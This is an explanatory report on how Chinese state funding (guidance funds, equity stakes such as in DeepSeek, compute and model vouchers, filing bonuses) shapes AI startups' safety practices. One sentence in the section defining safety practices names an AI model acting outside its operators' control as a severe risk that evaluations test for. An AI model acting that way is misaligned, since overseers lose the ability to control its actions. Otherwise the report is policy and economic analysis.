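# How state-funded AI incubators affect the safety practices of startups

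## What state-funded AI incubators provide and what safety practices are

State-funded AI incubators are programmes that give young companies space, computing power, money or services, with governments covering some or all of the cost. Governments also support AI startups through investment funds, grants and computing subsidies. Many governments offer some form of this support, and China's has the most detailed public record.

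Governments mostly set these programmes up to build an industry. Whether the resulting AI is safe is a separate matter, so funders and anyone evaluating them also need to know whether public money makes a startup's AI safer, makes it less safe, or has little effect.

It is hard to know how a startup would have behaved without state money. China's national AI fund put about 980 million yuan into the first funding round of DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). DeepSeek also received a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. These facts don't show that the state's money affected DeepSeek's safety practices. xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and the fund's money bought less than 0.3% of DeepSeek at the round's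 valuation of 350 billion yuan. A grade also covers a company on only one date and can't show how the same company would have behaved with different investors.

### Four forms of support

Equity is money in exchange for a share of the company. Caixin reports that the same national fund paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou. Local governments also buy equity, and TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) describes one such deal. Much of China's state equity comes from government guidance funds. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) defines these as public-private investment funds that aim both to earn financial returns and to advance industrial policy. They often invest through other funds, so the ministry or city that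 supplied the money may have no direct contact with the startup.

A grant is money that the company neither repays nor exchanges for shares. The US CHIPS and Science Act, with $52.7 billion for semiconductors, uses grants and tax credits. *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) contrasts it with China's national chip fund, which buys equity. Some Chinese provinces are now turning grants into investments. Yao (2026) reports in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* that Fujian's new seed fund of 1 billion yuan is the province's second pilot of this policy, called 拨改投, or roughly "from appropriation to investment". The change matters for safety because a grant agreement normally lists what the company must deliver, and a funder can add a safety test to that list. An investor has to negotiate for the test as a shareholder, often with a very small stake.

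Subsidised computing usually comes as vouchers. A compute voucher pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* puts the typical Chinese voucher at $140,000 to $200,000 and the maximum in Zhejiang province at 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). A model voucher pays part of the bill for using another company's AI model, so a firm that uses one may never train a model itself.

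Incubator services vary the most of the four. At the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, resident companies get a computing package worth 1 million yuan without applying for it, along with shared data sets, financing help, recruitment and introductions to customers, according to the Shanghai government's *Inside Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center* (2025). The center houses over 200 firms, including more than 60% of the city's registered large-model companies, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). Other incubators offer little beyond space. Yi (2025) reported in *Lingang’s Zero-Rent Startup Hub Attracts Over 110 Teams in One Month* that a state-owned developer in Shanghai's Lingang area charges no rent and drew more than 110 teams in just over a month.

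Incubators can also provide safety services directly. China Daily's *Shanghai's innovation center fuels AI large model development* (2024) lists an evaluation service among the Shanghai centre's five platforms. It also lists guidance on filing, the procedure by which China's internet regulator assesses and registers a generative AI service before public release. The city's own 2025 list includes talent services and customer matchmaking but no evaluation service, though the centre may well still run one. Someone evaluating the incubator would want to know what the service tests and how many resident startups use it, since a listing doesn't show that any startup has been tested.

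These forms of support can also overlap. An incubator manager quoted in Yicai's *Shanghai Swells Ranks of City's High-Tech Incubators to 18* said that each incubator holds equity in the firms it hosts. A startup's state landlord might therefore also own shares in it and pay part of its computing bill, with different terms for each arrangement.

### What counts as a safety practice

A safety practice is work that a startup does to find or reduce harm from its own AI. It has five parts here.

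Evaluation means finding out what a system can do, where it fails and what harm could follow. Red teaming is adversarial evaluation, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, defines both terms similarly.

Alignment training changes how a model behaves. Developers may train it on human judgements of its answers, examples of good conduct, or attacks it should learn to resist. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lists typical aims: avoiding toxic language, refusing to give unqualified advice, and refusing to help with misconduct.

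Security covers the protection of the model, its data and the machines it runs on from theft and tampering.

Incident reporting means telling someone outside the team when an AI system has caused harm. The World Internet Conference counts physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property as incidents. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In the other countries, a funder that wants reports may also have to set up a way to receive them.

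The last part is a published risk policy, in which a developer commits to particular tests and precautions as its models grow more capable. The number of companies with such a policy for frontier AI more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most startups are very different from these companies, and a firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model hardly needs the same document. But it could still write down what it will test before each release and who can stop the release.

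Selling safety products does not count as a safety practice under this definition. The national AI fund owns 8.95% of Chaitin Tech, which a tally republished in Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) lists as an AI security company. That investment may improve the supply of security tools, but it is not evidence that the fund's other companies use them.

Safety work also differs by the harm it is meant to prevent. Tsoy describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. That is a failure of ordinary reliability, while a leak of customer records would be a failure of ordinary security. If the same chatbot produced text that the state forbids, that would be a failure of content control. The underlying model might also be able to help a user plan a cyberattack or build a weapon, or might act outside its operators' control. Only a severe-risk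 evaluation tests for abilities or behaviour like these, which could cause very large harm.

These harms need different tests, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others. A model whose word filter catches every banned phrase may still be able to write working attack code. The World Internet Conference separates catastrophic risks from crime, false information, failures of critical systems and slower social effects, and recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the damage would be hard to reverse. The Future of Life Institute's index also grades current harms and "existential safety" separately, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. So when a subsidy rule mentions "safety" or "security", it matters which of these harms the officials had in mind, because a funder can have a strict rule about forbidden content and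 none about severe risks.

### Terms that tie money to safety

A safety condition is a term that makes public support, or its amount, depend on safety work or passing a safety test. There are five types, and the examples in the table all concern one invented programme in which a city pays half of a startup's computing bill.

| Type of condition | What the funder does | Example in the invented programme |
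|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Turns away firms or products that lack a safety credential | Only firms with a completed security audit may apply |
| Bonus | Pays more to firms that do safety work | The city pays 60% of the bill if the firm publishes its test results |
| Technical requirement | Specifies a safety feature or test result for the funded system | The funded model must pass a red-team test before release |
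| Money reserved for safety | Sets aside part of the support for safety work only | A tenth of the computing hours must go to evaluation |
| Repayment after a breach | Takes money back if the firm breaks a safety term | The firm returns the subsidy if it conceals an incident |

Real programmes combine these, and eligibility rules and technical requirements can be hard to tell apart, but timing helps distinguish them. A firm meets an eligibility rule before it is admitted and may never think about it again, whereas a technical requirement applies to what the firm builds with the money.

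According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, firms can spend China's model vouchers only on foundation models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This rule applies to the models a startup buys, not to the startup's own conduct, and its value for safety depends entirely on what registration tests. If the law already requires public AI services to register, the voucher rule adds some enforcement at most.

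### How funding can change safety

Conditions attached to funding are the most visible way that public money can improve a startup's safety practices. They work only if the firm does something it would not have done anyway, and if somebody checks that it did.

Funding also affects safety by changing what AI systems can do and who can use them, whether or not the contract mentions safety. It pays for computing time and engineers, which may advance the best systems or spread existing abilities to more developers and users, a process called capability diffusion. Compute vouchers seem to contribute mostly to diffusion. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they are large enough to train small specialised models or run existing ones, but not to train a large general-purpose model. The two effects create different safety problems. A more capable model may have dangerous abilities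 that nobody has yet tested for. Diffusion gives familiar abilities to hundreds of small firms, each of which has to do its own testing or trust somebody else's.

How much credit the state deserves for this depends on additionality, the part of an activity that would not have happened without public money. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a study by Martin Beraja and three co-authors of government and private venture investments in Chinese AI firms from 2000 to 2023. Of the 4,115 firms that had both kinds of investor, 71% took government money first. The brief's explanation is that the state's choice drew private investors in, and it may have. But some of those firms might have found private money a year later anyway, and the order of the investments alone cannot show whether they would have.

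Luong and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that guidance funds sometimes push private capital out of the market. Economists call this crowding out, when private spending falls because someone else now pays for the same thing. It can also happen to safety budgets. For example, a startup might set aside money for a red-team test, then move that money to marketing when the city offers to pay for the test. The city can show that it paid for safety work, even though the amount of testing hasn't changed.

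The remaining way incubators could affect safety is by changing firms' incentives. The evidence on this so far is mostly economic theory, with mixed conclusions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race to build a dangerous technology and divide their effort between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing makes them safer only if performance scales up faster than safety does, and under that condition cheaper computing for everyone would do harm. Subsidizing a single developer typically helps if it is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often makes matters worse if it is only somewhat more concerned. A funder who picks a slightly more careful applicant could therefore be making a mistake.

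Tsoy models a different relationship, between a company that supplies an AI model and the competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. This would support directing safety funding to model developers. However, Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so the argument doesn't apply to severe-risk evaluation.

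Both papers predict what firms would do if the assumptions held. A subsidy notice shows only what the funder asked for, so finding out what startups did with the money requires studying the startups themselves.

### How much money is involved

Published totals for China may measure funds' targets, the capital investors have committed, or the money that has reached companies. These amounts can differ widely. Luong and colleagues found that in early 2020 the guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined 11 trillion yuan target, and much of what such funds raise is never invested.

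The most recent broad figure is 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024. Wang specifies that this is committed capital, and that it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan without the funds for infrastructure partnerships. The Stanford brief reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, with 23% (about $210 billion) going to AI-related firms. The brief identified these firms by keywords in business registrations, a loose test that may overcount them.

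The national AI fund shows the same gap on a smaller scale. It has about 60 billion yuan committed, but the tally on Sina lists only about 5.4 billion yuan of traceable investments after 21 months, less than a tenth. The true sum is probably higher, because the fund has never published a list of its holdings and the tally has no amount for the fund's stake in Moonshot, another leading model developer.

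State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). A Chinese startup that wants to avoid public money, and any terms attached to it, now has few other sources of funding.

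## Find out who supplies the money and who sets the terms

The government body that supplies a startup's money often doesn't write the terms the startup signs. Chinese guidance funds usually invest through other funds, and each fund's manager can add conditions. Anyone looking for safety conditions therefore has to read several contracts, and it helps to know what the people who wrote each one stand to gain.

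### From a national fund to a startup

China's economic planning agency and the Ministry of Finance launched the national venture capital guidance fund in 2025 with 100 billion yuan. Wang describes how the money reaches startups. A national company invests in three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run, and the sub-funds buy shares in startups.

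National officials choose the priority sectors, such as AI, chips and quantum technology, and mostly leave the choice of companies to others. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, describes a 2018 rule that bases half of a guidance fund's score on "policy performance", meaning how much capital the fund attracts and whether private money goes to the favoured sectors. The rest covers management and accurate records, with financial returns added once the fund matures. The management score includes "risk control", but this most likely means the risk of losing money, not the risk that an AI system causes harm, because the rule is about investment funds.

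Provinces and cities also have guidance funds, and their terms are more specific. Wang writes that local officials change posts every three to five years and want progress they can show at their next review. Many of them impose a reinvestment requirement (返投), which obliges companies to bring capital back to the local economy in some form. For example, a city might put 100 million yuan into a sub-fund on condition that 150 million yuan is invested in companies that are in the city or move there. Wei and colleagues add that local governments normally restrict a fund to certain places or sectors and expect private investors to put in two to three times as much as the guidance fund does.

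At the sub-fund, a manager called the general partner picks the startups. The limited partners supply the money and take the profit or loss. Governments usually invest as limited partners, who in principle stay out of individual decisions, but many governments get involved anyway. Wei and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 29% of guidance funds gave finance departments or state-asset supervisors final approval of investments. A quarter gave these agencies seats on the investment committee, and 31% admitted them as observers. Some general partners are themselves state bodies. Luong and colleagues found that a government can hire a state-owned investment company or set up its own management institution.

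Private managers mainly want to earn a return for their investors, and the best can often do so without state money. An executive at a leading venture capital firm told Wei and colleagues that firms like theirs have plenty of other ways to raise money, while lower-tier firms are more willing to accept government terms. A disproportionate share of state money may therefore go through managers with little power to negotiate its terms.

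National money is a small part of the funding that reaches a startup. The national fund's planners hope to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital, or ten yuan for each yuan of the fund's own. If a ministry wanted startups to run severe-risk evaluations, it would have to make the regional funds require them of the sub-funds, and the sub-funds would have to write the requirement into their agreements with startups. If either left it out, the startup would have no duty to run them.

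### How a 20-year fund comes to want results in five

In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to invest early and for the long term, according to Chen. Guidance funds can do this in principle, because they last 15 to 20 years. But Wang found that investors often demand returns within three to five years once the funds' money reaches companies.

Officials' short terms explain part of the difference. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that a new leader does not want responsibility for a predecessor's fund and tends to set up another one instead. An official therefore gains little from a project that will succeed only after they have left.

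Private managers add their own deadline through the redemption clause, which obliges a company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it fails to go public by a certain date or misses a revenue or valuation target. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one, and that in roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A startup that takes 50 million yuan at 8% simple interest and promises to go public within five years would owe the investor 70 million yuan if it missed the date. It would probably have to find the money just after investors had lost confidence in it.

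Investors have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively. Some pursue founders' personal assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national debtor blacklist. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use a buyback right once they have it, so an investor who might have waited for the company to recover now has a reason to claim the money at once.

Wang reports that companies give up longer-term ambitions for quick, tangible projects to meet local targets. The paper does not discuss safety work, so the effect on it is an inference, but some safety work looks vulnerable to the same pressure. A startup might need a year to build a team that can test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, and if it then delays a release because of a bad result, it could miss the revenue target in its redemption clause. Quick and visible safety work may fare better,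 since a data leak or a regulator's penalty shortly before a listing would hurt the investors too. The deadlines might therefore affect the type of safety work a startup does more than the amount.

The state is also not to blame for all of this. Most Chinese venture deals include redemption clauses, so a startup that took only private money would probably have signed one too. Isolating the effect of government money requires comparing state-funded and privately funded startups with similar deadlines.

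### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

China's main national fund for AI has a much simpler structure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025. According to the tally on Sina, 60 billion of the fund's 60.06 billion yuan came from a single limited partner, the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank were the main original backers of the semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. The AI fund will run for 13 years and can invest only in AI.

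The fund has one backer and invests directly, so it has fewer parties to satisfy than a regional sub-fund. If the ministries wanted to attach a safety condition to equity, they could probably do it most easily through this fund, at least in deals where the startup needs the money.

The tally lists about 16 investments, drawn from company registrations and press reports. The evidence for the four best-known AI holdings differs in strength.

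| Company | Holding according to the tally | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28%, for about 980 million yuan | Company registration records from July 2026 |
| Kling AI | About 1.14%, for 1.4 billion yuan | Caixin gives the same figures |
| Moonshot | Led a round of more than $3.5 billion; no stake or amount given | News coverage confirms other state investors, but not this fund |
| Chaitin Tech | 8.95%; no amount given | None beyond the tally |

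Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, also has several state investors. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation’s top AI startups* lists the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group and the state telecom company China Mobile. All three invested in the first half of 2026, in a funding round led by the venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company. Their stakes are not public, so the state's total share is hard to determine.

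Wang describes the AI fund as aimed at early-stage ventures, but some of its known investments do not fit that description well. They include DeepSeek, at a valuation of hundreds of billions of yuan, and a 0.8% stake in iFlytek, a long-established speech technology company. Smaller firms might depend more on the fund and so accept more of its terms, but they could be among the holdings that outsiders have not identified. Because so little of the fund's money has been traced, it is difficult to compare the safety practices of companies it supports with those of companies it does not, since some companies that appear unsupported may have received its money.

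### What 0.28% of DeepSeek buys

The registered stake of 0.28% fits a first-round valuation of 350 billion yuan, the top of the 320–350 billion yuan range that *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (证券时报, 2026) derived from other investors' disclosures. A source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, which would have made the stake slightly under 0.25%.

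智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that every investor in DeepSeek's first round except the AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Those investors gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company went public sooner. The AI fund holds its shares directly, so it seems to have a vote, while the internet company Tencent, which paid about ten times as much, has none.

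With 0.28% of the votes, however, the fund cannot pass or block a decision on its own. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, some 40% of the round, which Jiang reports was meant to keep him in charge. A small shareholder can sometimes negotiate special rights, such as a board seat, a veto or access to internal documents. The reported terms include no such right for the fund, but its full agreement with DeepSeek is not public.

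DeepSeek's later dealings suggest that investors had little power to ask for more. It raised a second round of 105.5 billion yuan in October 2026, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that investors who asked for better conditions mostly found no room to negotiate. The company vetted its investors, gave them few documents and turned at least one away. A state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through the holding structure. An investor that cannot change a deal's financial terms is unlikely to win a new requirement for safety testing.

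State investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. By a rough calculation, their 27% bought 4.6% of DeepSeek. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the brokerage Citic Securities, which invested through a platform that again gave investors no votes, as 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. China Mobile's indirect share works out at about 1.3% of the company, several times the AI fund's original stake, but it comes with less formal say.

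The AI fund invested a further 1 billion yuan, according to 智东西, and company records are consistent with this. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million yuan, the figure in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), to 19.92 million. The second-round platform's 17.265% stake accounts for almost all of the increase. The rest equals about 0.16% of the company, a stake worth 1 billion yuan at the new valuation. If those shares belong to the AI fund, it now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek in total, after the dilution of its first stake.

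The state has much stronger ways to influence DeepSeek than these shares. In 2021, regulators fined the technology company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour. They also had the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps removed from app stores during a cybersecurity investigation. Wang recounts both cases, and the regulators did not act as shareholders in either. State companies also control resources that AI developers need. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state-backed investors can offer computing power and data as well as capital. DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, which requires approval from Chinese securities authorities.

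So if DeepSeek improved its safety practices after June 2026, the AI fund's investment would probably be a weak cause, if it was one at all. A new regulation or preparations for the listing could have the same effect. The fund would be a more likely cause if the change matched a term in its agreement, or if other companies in its portfolio changed at the same time while similar companies outside it did not.

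### How fund managers see government investors

DeepSeek is unusually powerful for a startup. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) provides evidence on ordinary deals, from a field experiment on how Chinese fund managers view government money. The researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that collects investment data and introduces fund managers to investors. In late 2019, Zero2IPO sent a survey to 1,600 venture capital and private equity managers, and 688 replied.

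Each manager rated 20 invented investors on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose each profile's features, such as size, location and government ties, to separate the effect of those ties from the effect of wealth, since state investors tend to be richer. They told managers to assume each investor was already interested. The managers knew the profiles were artificial but had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors. A parallel survey asked 312 investors to rate fund managers.

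On average, managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity firms disliked investors with government ties enough that they would forgo nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid them, according to *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a study summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. The most successful private managers disliked government money the most, while managers with some government ownership were indifferent. Central government agencies were the least popular, but managers were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can help with permits and taxes.

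In 2021 the researchers surveyed 361 of the managers again to find out why. The managers complained most about political interference in decisions, followed by changing government policy and a lack of professional staff. SCCEI notes that they did not seem bothered by government investors' shorter time horizons, which gives some reason to doubt the argument about rushed returns. State investors may be less impatient than critics think, or private managers may work to such short deadlines themselves that they notice no difference.

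The experiment gives some reason to think that government investors can change what funds do, since managers would be unlikely to give up so much money to avoid an investor that didn't interfere. But the interference they had in mind was over which companies to fund, and the survey did not ask about safety. Although the paper often calls the managers "firms", no startups took part, and startup founders might welcome an investor that fund managers would avoid.

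The results are also from 2019, and state-affiliated investors now supply most of the capital in China's private equity market, so a fund manager who dislikes government money may have to take it anyway. If the best managers still avoid it where they can, safety conditions attached to state equity would tend not to apply to the startups those managers fund.

### Where a safety condition might appear

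Wang and Wei and colleagues report fund terms on sector, location, matching capital and repayment. DeepSeek's reported terms cover voting and the sale of shares. None of these is a safety condition. This is only weak evidence that the contracts lack safety conditions, because investors rarely publish their agreements and researchers studying how funds raise money have little reason to record a clause on red teaming.

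An evaluator would need three kinds of document. A fund's rules set out what it may invest in and how the government will score the fund. The partnership agreement between a fund and its sub-fund contains any duties the manager must pass on. The startup's shareholder agreement contains its promises to investors, including the targets that trigger redemption if missed. General language about "risk control" or "compliance with the law" in these documents would not count as a safety condition.

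Chinese governments enforce the fund terms they care about. Wei and colleagues report that in 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. A rule from the same year lets guidance funds withdraw from a sub-fund that seriously breaches its obligations. A funder could in principle list a missed safety evaluation among those breaches, but the money might be hard to recover because sub-funds in this position usually lack the cash to repay.

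## Read Chinese subsidy rules for safety conditions

Chinese local governments publish the rules for their computing and model vouchers. Many also publish application guides, and some list the firms they plan to pay. An evaluator can therefore check a subsidy for safety conditions much more easily than an equity deal. The most common condition is a filing with the internet regulator. A few rules reward other safety tests, and most of the remaining terms are meant to stop firms from misusing public money.

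### How to read a rule

Officials can change a draft before they adopt it, so it helps to check whether a text is final before reading its terms. A draft normally has 征求意见稿 ("version for comment") in its title, while a final rule has a document number and an issue date. For example, Chongqing's software policy of December 2025 is a numbered notice from five city agencies and lasts until the end of 2027. A final policy may still leave important conditions to a later application guide.

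The reader then needs to find out who may apply, which costs count, what raises the amount, what applicants must prove and what happens if they break the terms. The AI model voucher in E-Town (北京经济技术开发区), a development zone in south-east Beijing, is an example. The zone's guide for the first half of 2026, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, limits the voucher to organisations that operate there and have had no major administrative penalty or criminal record in three years. The voucher pays up to half the cost of using a model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year, but nothing towards hardware or staff. Safety work does not raise the rate. Applicants submit contracts, invoices and usage records and sign a pledge. The guide has no repayment clause, though the pledge may contain one.

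Applicants must also prove that the model they bought has a filing. The guide quotes the 2024 policy clause behind the voucher, but that clause does not mention filings, so anyone who read only the clause would miss this condition. A hospital can meet it by looking the model up on the regulator's public list, without doing any testing.

The Chinese term 备案 (filing) needs particular care because it can refer to different procedures. Guangzhou's guide to filings describes an algorithm filing, in which the company submits a safety self-assessment, and a model filing, which provincial officials pass to the national regulator. A startup that offers the public a service built on somebody else's filed model goes through a separate procedure called registration (登记). The law requires a model filing only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a developer that sells to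 a few factories may not need one.

The other term is 安全, which means both safety and security and often refers to accidents at work. The Guangdong industry department's call for industrial AI projects (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2025) excludes firms that have had a major accident involving quality, 安全 or the environment. This most likely refers to events such as factory fires, and probably would not cover a chatbot that helped someone plan a cyberattack.

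### Filings as a condition and as a reward

Several programmes admit only firms or products that have completed a filing or registration. Beijing's 2025 compute voucher had a category for general-purpose AI agents, which needed a generative AI approval number and more than 50,000 daily users. The 2026 voucher has a category for models filed or registered since 1 January. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports that firms in Guangzhou's Haizhu district with a model or algorithm registration can claim part of what they spend on running models or optimising training.

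Other governments, including Chongqing, pay firms for the filing itself. Haizhu does so under an earlier set of rules that Laoyaoba reprinted. A draft for Beijing's sub-centre in the east of the city and the revised AI measures for Shenzhen's Longgang district offer similar rewards.

| Programme | Status | What a filing brings | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Town model voucher, early 2026 | Final; applications closed in July 2026 | Customers can claim up to 50% of the model's cost, up to 5 million yuan a year | Eligibility rule |
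| Beijing compute voucher, 2026 | Final | Up to 10% of computing rent for a new filing, up to 300,000 yuan | Eligibility rule |
| Haizhu support for model use | Announced in August 2026 | Up to 50% of eligible costs, up to 1.5 million yuan a year | Eligibility rule |
| Chongqing | Final | 500,000 yuan for a first filing | Bonus |
| Haizhu, earlier rules | Final | Up to 1 million yuan for a first filing | Bonus |
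| Beijing's sub-centre | Draft | Up to 1 million yuan | Bonus |
| Longgang | Revised text with no start date | Up to 500,000 yuan per model, up to 2 million yuan a year | Bonus |

These sums can matter to a small company. The sub-centre's draft caps its compute voucher at 500,000 yuan a year, so a startup could receive twice as much for one filing as for a year of computing. However, the draft also requires the filed product to have done well in practical use, so the reward is partly for commercial success.

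Haizhu and the sub-centre both offer up to 1 million yuan for a generative AI filing but only 200,000 for the filing that covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Officials presumably consider the generative AI filing harder, more valuable or both.

A bonus for a first filing has two weaknesses as a safety condition. The law already required many recipients to file, so the city may be paying for filings it would have received anyway. The city also pays the bonus only once and gives no further money for testing the next version or reporting an incident. Longgang's reward per model is slightly better in this respect, because a firm can claim the full rate for up to four models a year.

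The larger computing subsidies often have no filing condition. E-Town offers up to 20 million yuan a year for computing, four times the maximum for the model voucher, and the eligibility conditions in its guide for late 2025, 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*, do not include a filing. Chongqing's 20% compute voucher for developers of AI agents doesn't require one either. One practical reason is that a startup cannot file a model it has not yet trained. But these vouchers usually reimburse costs the firm has already paid, so a city could hold back part of the money until the filing was complete.

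Beijing's 2026 voucher may come close to doing so. Its main conditions mention a new filing only in the category worth up to 300,000 yuan. But the annexed document list requires firms that use computing to submit proof of a filing or registration, without limiting this to one category. If officials apply the list literally, the condition also covers the category for research institutions, which can receive up to 30 million yuan. An evaluator would have to ask the city which reading it uses.

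### What the Zhuhai bonus is worth

Under draft measures of March 2025, the southern city of Zhuhai would pay up to 50% of a firm's computing bill, or up to 60% if the firm had a filing for a generative AI service or a deep synthesis algorithm. No firm could receive more than 10 million yuan a year.

For a bill of *B* million yuan, the maximum subsidy in millions of yuan is therefore the smaller of 0.5*B* and 10 without a filing, and the smaller of 0.6*B* and 10 with one. The filing is worth the difference between these two amounts.

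| Annual computing bill (million yuan) | Subsidy without a filing | Subsidy with a filing | Value of the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 16.67 | 8.33 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 18 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bonus for having a filing grows with the computing bill until the bill reaches about 16.7 million yuan, where a firm with a filing hits the subsidy cap. Above that, only the subsidy for a firm without a filing keeps rising, so each additional million yuan of computing reduces the bonus by half a million. From 20 million yuan upwards, both firms receive the maximum subsidy and there is no bonus.

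The largest users of computing therefore have no extra reason to file, although they are the firms most likely to be training powerful models. Large developers may file anyway, in which case the city loses little by not offering them a bonus. If Zhuhai wanted to reward them too, it could raise the cap to 12 million yuan for firms with a filing, which would make the bonus worth 2 million yuan on every bill of 20 million or more.

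For a medium-sized firm, Zhuhai's draft is more generous than Chongqing's reward. A startup with a steady annual bill of 10 million yuan could gain 1 million yuan every year, while Chongqing pays 500,000 once. But Zhuhai would accept a deep synthesis filing for the full bonus, even though other cities reward that filing less. A firm that needed only a deep synthesis filing would therefore have no extra reason to attempt the one that other cities reward more.

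The final measures, which city officials presented on 28 May 2025, may not include the bonus. GMT8 Press' *Zhuhai provided up to 30 million yuan in funding* (2025) describes 11 measures, one more than the draft, and gives the same cap of 10 million yuan. KrASIA's *Zhuhai launches push into AI, robotics* reports vouchers for up to 50% of computing costs. Neither article mentions the 60% rate, but both are short summaries that could have left it out. The calculation therefore shows the incentive Zhuhai proposed, which may differ from what firms were later offered.

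The two summaries also give different amounts. GMT8 Press reports 5 billion yuan for compute vouchers and 1 billion for model vouchers, while KrASIA reports 600 million for the whole package. Mistranslating the Chinese unit 亿 (100 million) as "billion" would explain the difference, because 5亿 plus 1亿 is 600 million. If that happened, Zhuhai kept the draft's 500 million yuan for computing and cut the model vouchers from 300 million to 100 million.

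### Safety work among the eligible costs

A subsidy can affect safety by leaving out certain costs. Shanghai's vouchers cover rent for AI computing but exclude "storage, network, security and other services", according to the call for applications from the city's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Beijing's city vouchers for 2025 and 2026 and E-Town's compute voucher have the same exclusion, as does a draft from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局). Officials seem to have copied a standard phrase, and probably didn't intend to discourage safety work.

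The phrase still makes security more expensive relative to computing. Shanghai's AI measures of July 2025 set the ordinary computing subsidy at up to 30% of the rent. At the full 30%, a startup that rents 1 million yuan of computing pays 700,000 yuan itself, but it pays the full price for a cloud company's security service.

The phrase lists security beside storage and networks, so it most likely refers to services such as firewalls and intrusion monitoring. A startup that rented chips to red-team its own model could probably still claim the rent, since applicants need only pledge to use the computing to develop or apply their own large models. But nothing in the forms encourages this. The sample usage record lists only training jobs, and the sample project descriptions concern goals such as smoother video and more accurate drawings of hands.

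Shanghai's 2025 measures also pay up to half the cost of platforms for services that include AI safety governance and testing, with a cap of 20 million yuan. The city's measures for manufacturing fund security solutions for industrial models and agents. A consultation text for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, offers up to 30 million yuan for shared platforms, including ones for model testing and for safety and ethics. The sub-centre's draft offers up to 500,000 yuan.

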